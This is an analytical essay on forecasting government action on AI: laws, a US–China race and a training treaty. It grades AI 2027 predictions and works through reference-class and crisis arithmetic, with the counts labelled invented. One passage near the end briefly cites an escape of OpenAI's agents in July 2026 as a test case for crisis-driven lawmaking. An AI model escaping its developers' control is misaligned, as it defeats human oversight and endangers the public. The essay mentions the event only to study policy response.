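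There is less evidence about ordinary policy. In Tetlock's larger study, experts had trouble beating base rates when they predicted policy changes, but this doesn't show whether they expected too much change or too little. There appears to be no published count of how many policy questions on forecasting websites resolve "no", though users of these sites like to say that "nothing ever happens". Even a high share of "no" wouldn't prove bias. If 88 of 100 questions resolved "no", an average forecast of 12% for "yes" would show no overall bias, while an average of 20% would be 8 percentage points too high.

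### Grades for *AI 2027*

The published gradings of *AI 2027* cover technology much more than governments. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario has governments do little in 2025, so there was almost nothing about them to grade.

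An independent project, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), follows 53 predictions. It rates 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 are "emerging", and 9 can't be tested yet. The success rate depends on which of these belong in the denominator:

- 27 ÷ 53 ≈ 51% of all the predictions
- 27 ÷ 44 ≈ 61% of those that can be tested
- 27 ÷ 31 ≈ 87% of those with a clear verdict

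The tracker's author thinks that predictions about security and government are running early, especially those about the Pentagon and the AI companies, but gives no separate count for them.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) looks at the government predictions most closely. The forecasting company had contributed to the scenario's timeline forecasts and expected slower progress than the scenario's authors, partly because it expected government intervention. By April 2026 it found the parallels between the scenario and real events unnerving. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, well before the Pentagon turns to OpenBrain in the scenario. The government had also threatened to use emergency production powers against an AI company, as it does in the scenario.

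Some of these matches are loose. In the scenario, officials use the production powers to concentrate computing power in one company, whereas the real threat was meant to make Anthropic drop its restrictions. FutureSearch also compares the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic with a passage in which individual "AI safety sympathizers" lose their jobs. Readers who know the outcome can find a resemblance in almost any detailed story. FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many details were right.

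A stricter test uses only government moves whose forecast dates have passed. Two of the main ones were due by December 2026. The first, the Pentagon's contract, came early. Integration was slow on classified networks, as expected, but unclassified chatbots reached half of the Pentagon's staff in seven months. There was no public sign of the second, China's nationalization of AI research, though a secret programme could exist. One early result and one apparent miss are too few to establish a bias in either direction.

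The government project Aschenbrenner predicted isn't due until 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to judge.

### Too slow on technology

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, although sceptics say they expect too much from governments. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

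Some forecasts were far off. In December 2024, the median answer of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

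At least one group came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and, according to the AI Futures Project, 7 points too high on a test of software engineering. "Almost everyone" is therefore too strong for 2025, at least among people who follow AI closely enough to answer such a survey.

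Todd and most other forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. This is some evidence that people can underestimate a technology without underestimating how fast institutions absorb it. But GDP mostly reflects what companies and households do, and a government can pass a law before AI has a measurable effect on the economy.

A forecaster who assumes that the whole world moves at a single moderate pace could predict that a technology will arrive later than it does and that governments will respond faster than they do. These two errors at least partly cancel in the predicted date of the response. Suppose someone expects a dangerous AI capability in 2030 and a law one year later. If the capability arrives in 2027 and the law takes four years, the law appears in 2031, as predicted. The forecast gets a perfect score for the date of the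 law, although it was wrong by three years about when the capability would arrive and by three years about how long the government would take. People would also live with the capability for four years before there was a law, three years longer than the forecast implied.

No study appears to have scored the same people on their forecasts of both a capability's arrival and the delay before a government responds. A simple study could ask each person when the capability will arrive and how many years later a named government response will follow, then score the two answers separately so that an error in one doesn't hide an error in the other. Until someone does this, the claim that forecasters make both errors is plausible but unproven.

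Technology forecasts can also implicitly depend on a forecast about governments. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To turn this into an unconditional prediction, a reader has to estimate the chance of such a slowdown.

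### A forecast in steps

Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2031, the United States will have a law in force that lets the government block the release of dangerous AI models. A bill that has passed only one chamber doesn't count, and neither does an executive order.

The next step is to choose two different reference classes, to see how much the forecast depends on the choice. One could be federal laws that let an agency keep a new kind of product, such as an untested drug, off the market. The other could be attempts to regulate digital technology nationally. The laws in the first class are more like the proposed rule, but the bills in the second face an industry and a Congress more like those the rule would face.

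The counts that follow are invented. In years without a crisis, the first class produced 4 laws in 60 years of waiting, or 6.7% a year, and the second produced 1 in 30, or 3.3%. The years of waiting include efforts that are still unfinished, as they did for past treaties. With equal weight on each class, the ordinary yearly chance is

(6.7% + 3.3%) ÷ 2 = 5%.

Over five years this gives 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

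The last step adds a crisis. Assume a 10% chance each year that a lasting crisis begins, and a 50% yearly chance of a law from the year it begins. Let Q(t) be the chance that year t ends with neither a crisis nor a law, and K(t) the chance that it ends with a crisis but still no law. Then

Q(t) = 0.9 × 0.95 × Q(t − 1)

K(t) = 0.5 × [K(t − 1) + 0.1 × Q(t − 1)].

The calculation starts with Q = 1 and K = 0, and the chance that a law is in force is whatever remains.

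| End of year | No crisis, no law | Crisis, no law yet | Law in force | Law in force, without the crisis term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85.5% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 2028 | 73.1% | 6.8% | 20.1% | 9.8% |
| 2029 | 62.5% | 7.0% | 30.5% | 14.3% |
| 2030 | 53.4% | 6.6% | 39.9% | 18.5% |
| 2031 | 45.7% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 22.6% |

The possibility of a crisis more than doubles the five-year chance, from 23% to 48%, even though a crisis has only a 41% chance of beginning. Rare budget jumps have a large effect on average growth for the same reason. A forecaster who used only quiet years would predict too slow a response, while treating a crisis as certain would make the prediction far too fast.

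Changing one input at a time shows which of them deserve the most thought:

| Input | Lower value | Five-year chance | Higher value | Five-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yearly chance of a law (5%) | 2% | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Yearly chance of a law once a crisis begins (50%) | 20% | 36% | 80% | 53% |
| Yearly chance that a crisis begins (10%) | 5% | 37% | 20% | 66% |

Raising the chance that a crisis produces a law in the same year from 50% to 80% adds only about five percentage points to the forecast. Even at 100%, the forecast would be 54%, because a crisis probably won't come in time. A forecast of fast government action therefore depends more on how likely a crisis is than on how forcefully Washington would respond to one.

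The word "lasting" also does a good deal of work. If each crisis lost its effect after a year, the yearly chance would be

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%,

and the five-year chance would fall to 39%.

A forecast can count crises twice if it adds a crisis term to an ordinary rate. Past laws often followed disasters, so a rate taken from all past years already includes some of the disasters' effect. The ordinary rate should come only from quiet years, and a forecaster who can't separate quiet years from crisis years should use a smaller crisis term.

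### Applying the steps to a race

A suitable milestone for an arms race is that the American and Chinese governments have each committed to a government-led project to build the most advanced AI. The best existing forecast covers only the United States. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the chance that, if the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold appeared in the United States by 2035, a government-led project would have built it. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop training and also acquired the finished model.

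The average answer was 34%, with an average 90% range of 11 to 61%. The forecasters gave 28% and the policy experts 40%. Discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Before answering, participants saw data on 35 past American innovations, sorted into five reference classes:

| Reference class | Share led by the government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
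| Dual-use technologies | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

AI plausibly belongs in all five classes, so the choice of class can more than triple the starting figure. These shares also show who led projects that succeeded, not how long the government took to decide. To estimate a yearly rate, a forecaster would need a list of the times officials seriously considered such a project, including proposals they rejected and proposals still undecided, such as the 2024 commission's.

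The participants noted that AI might advance too quickly for the government to start a project in time. If the worked forecast's 5%, 50% and 10% applied to a government commitment, the chance of one would be 48% within five years but only 20% within two. Someone who moves the arrival of powerful AI from 2031 to 2028 should therefore lower the chance that the government leads the work, unless faster progress also makes a crisis more likely. To keep the two-year chance near 48%, the yearly chance of a crisis would have to rise from 10% to a little over 40%. This is a large increase, but it isn't absurd if AI is improving as fast as Lifland and colleagues believe.

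A race needs both governments to commit. If each had a 48% chance of committing and they acted independently, the chance that both would commit is about 23%. But the same crisis could push both to commit. If they shared every crisis and otherwise decided independently, the chance would be about a third. It would be higher still if one government might launch a project in response to the other's.

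A government is also much more likely to commit to a new weapon by the end of 2031 than to field it by then. If the weapon needs four years from the decision to initial operational capability (IOC), as Polaris did from approval to its first patrol, the decision has to come by the end of 2027. The chance therefore falls from 48% for commitment to less than 10% for IOC. For software that needs only a year, the chance of IOC is about 40%.

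### Applying the steps to a treaty

For a treaty, the milestone could be the United States and China signing, by the end of 2031, a binding agreement that limits AI training. Past arms control efforts produced signed agreements at a rate of roughly 5 to 8% a year, counted from the first formal proposal. The two governments don't yet have a text to discuss, so 2% is a reasonable starting estimate for an ordinary year.

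The crisis figure should be lower than for a domestic law, because both rivals have to agree. The record is mixed. The Soviet Union and the United States signed the test ban about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, but they reached no agreement on nuclear weapons for many years after Hiroshima. If the chance of an agreement is 15% a year during a crisis, with the same 10% chance that a crisis begins, the five-year chance is about 23%. Without the crisis term, it is just under 10%.

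Crises can also make a treaty less likely. If Chinese AI agents disabled an American power grid, Washington might prefer retaliation to talks. If half of all crises reduced the chance of signature to zero while they lasted, the forecast would fall to about 15%. Whether a crisis pushes governments toward or away from talks is as important for a treaty as the size of the crisis. A hostile incident would probably make a race more likely, however.

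### Where judgement enters, and what should change the forecast

Doing the arithmetic is easier than choosing the reference classes, deciding how to weight them and defining a crisis, and past cases can't settle any of these choices. The chance of a crisis is especially hard to check. In 1997 Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the generalists gave 13%. The specialists scored better because nobody used one, but they would have scored worse if someone had, and a single outcome can't show which estimate was closer to the true probability.

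The crisis term is also a conditional forecast, a prediction of what a government will do if something else happens first. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts because decision-makers can use them to see how their choices might change the outcome.

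They also recommend deciding in advance which observations will prompt a reassessment, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks. For forecasts of government action, the triggers should be steps that governments seldom take unless they intend to follow through, such as a committee vote on a bill, an appropriation for a named project or a joint draft of a treaty. Speeches and strategy papers should count for much less, since many of them lead to no action.

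A crisis should change the forecast at once. If one begins in 2027 and the year ends without a law, the inputs imply a 94% chance of a law by the end of 2031. But the forecaster should also learn from a crisis that produces nothing. Suppose two views seem equally likely at first, that a crisis gives a 50% yearly chance of a law or that it gives only 10%. After two crisis years without a law, the more optimistic view has a probability of

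0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.9²) ≈ 24%,

and the expected chance for the next year falls from 30% to about 19%.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a small test of the 50% rate. If it was a crisis in this sense, the rate implied a 75% chance that there would still be no law five months later, so the absence of one in December is only weak evidence against the rate. If another eighteen months pass without a law, supporters of a high crisis rate will have to lower it or explain why the escape didn't count as a crisis. They should write down their definition of a crisis before then.

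### Whether AI breaks every reference class

Many people who expect very fast change would reject this exercise. Laws, treaties and weapons used to take years because people had to draft, negotiate, test and build everything themselves. If AI can do that work, past delays will be of little use for predicting future ones. AI may also create a threat so large and sudden that no earlier crisis resembles it. Todd's review supports this objection, because superforecasters, who often rely on reference classes, were among those who underestimated AI the most.

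They were wrong about technology, however, partly because of which past they used. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent, faster trend would continue or fall back to the older one, so he often put his forecasts halfway between. The faster trend was also a reference class, and using it would have made his forecasts more accurate. For government forecasts, the lesson is to look for signs that the usual delays are shrinking. The evidence up to late 2026 is mixed. The Pentagon spread chatbots in months, but delegates in Geneva spent their last night arguing over a verb, and the Pentagon still needed months of security testing to add another chatbot.

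*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about AI's effects rest largely on different views of history and technological change, not on technical facts. It cites the historian Henry Adams, who in the early 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal output to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. One bad extrapolation doesn't refute today's predictions, and the paper predates AI's successes in mathematics in 2026. Its argument also applies to sceptics, who rely on a theory of history when they assume that institutions will remain as slow as before.

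The claim that AI is unique also doesn't say which way a forecast should move. AI could help officials draft and enforce rules faster, or it could change so quickly that every rule is obsolete before it takes effect. A forecaster who takes the objection seriously can give it a weight. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI makes the old delays irrelevant, and that in this case the government acts by 2031 with 90% probability. The forecast becomes

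0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 90% ≈ 57%.

If AI instead left the government too far behind to act, and the chance of a law were only 10%, the same weight would lower the forecast to about 41%. Even giving equal weight to the old pattern and the faster one would produce a forecast of only 69%. A forecaster could get close to certainty only by being nearly sure both that the old delays will disappear and that governments will use the extra speed to act.
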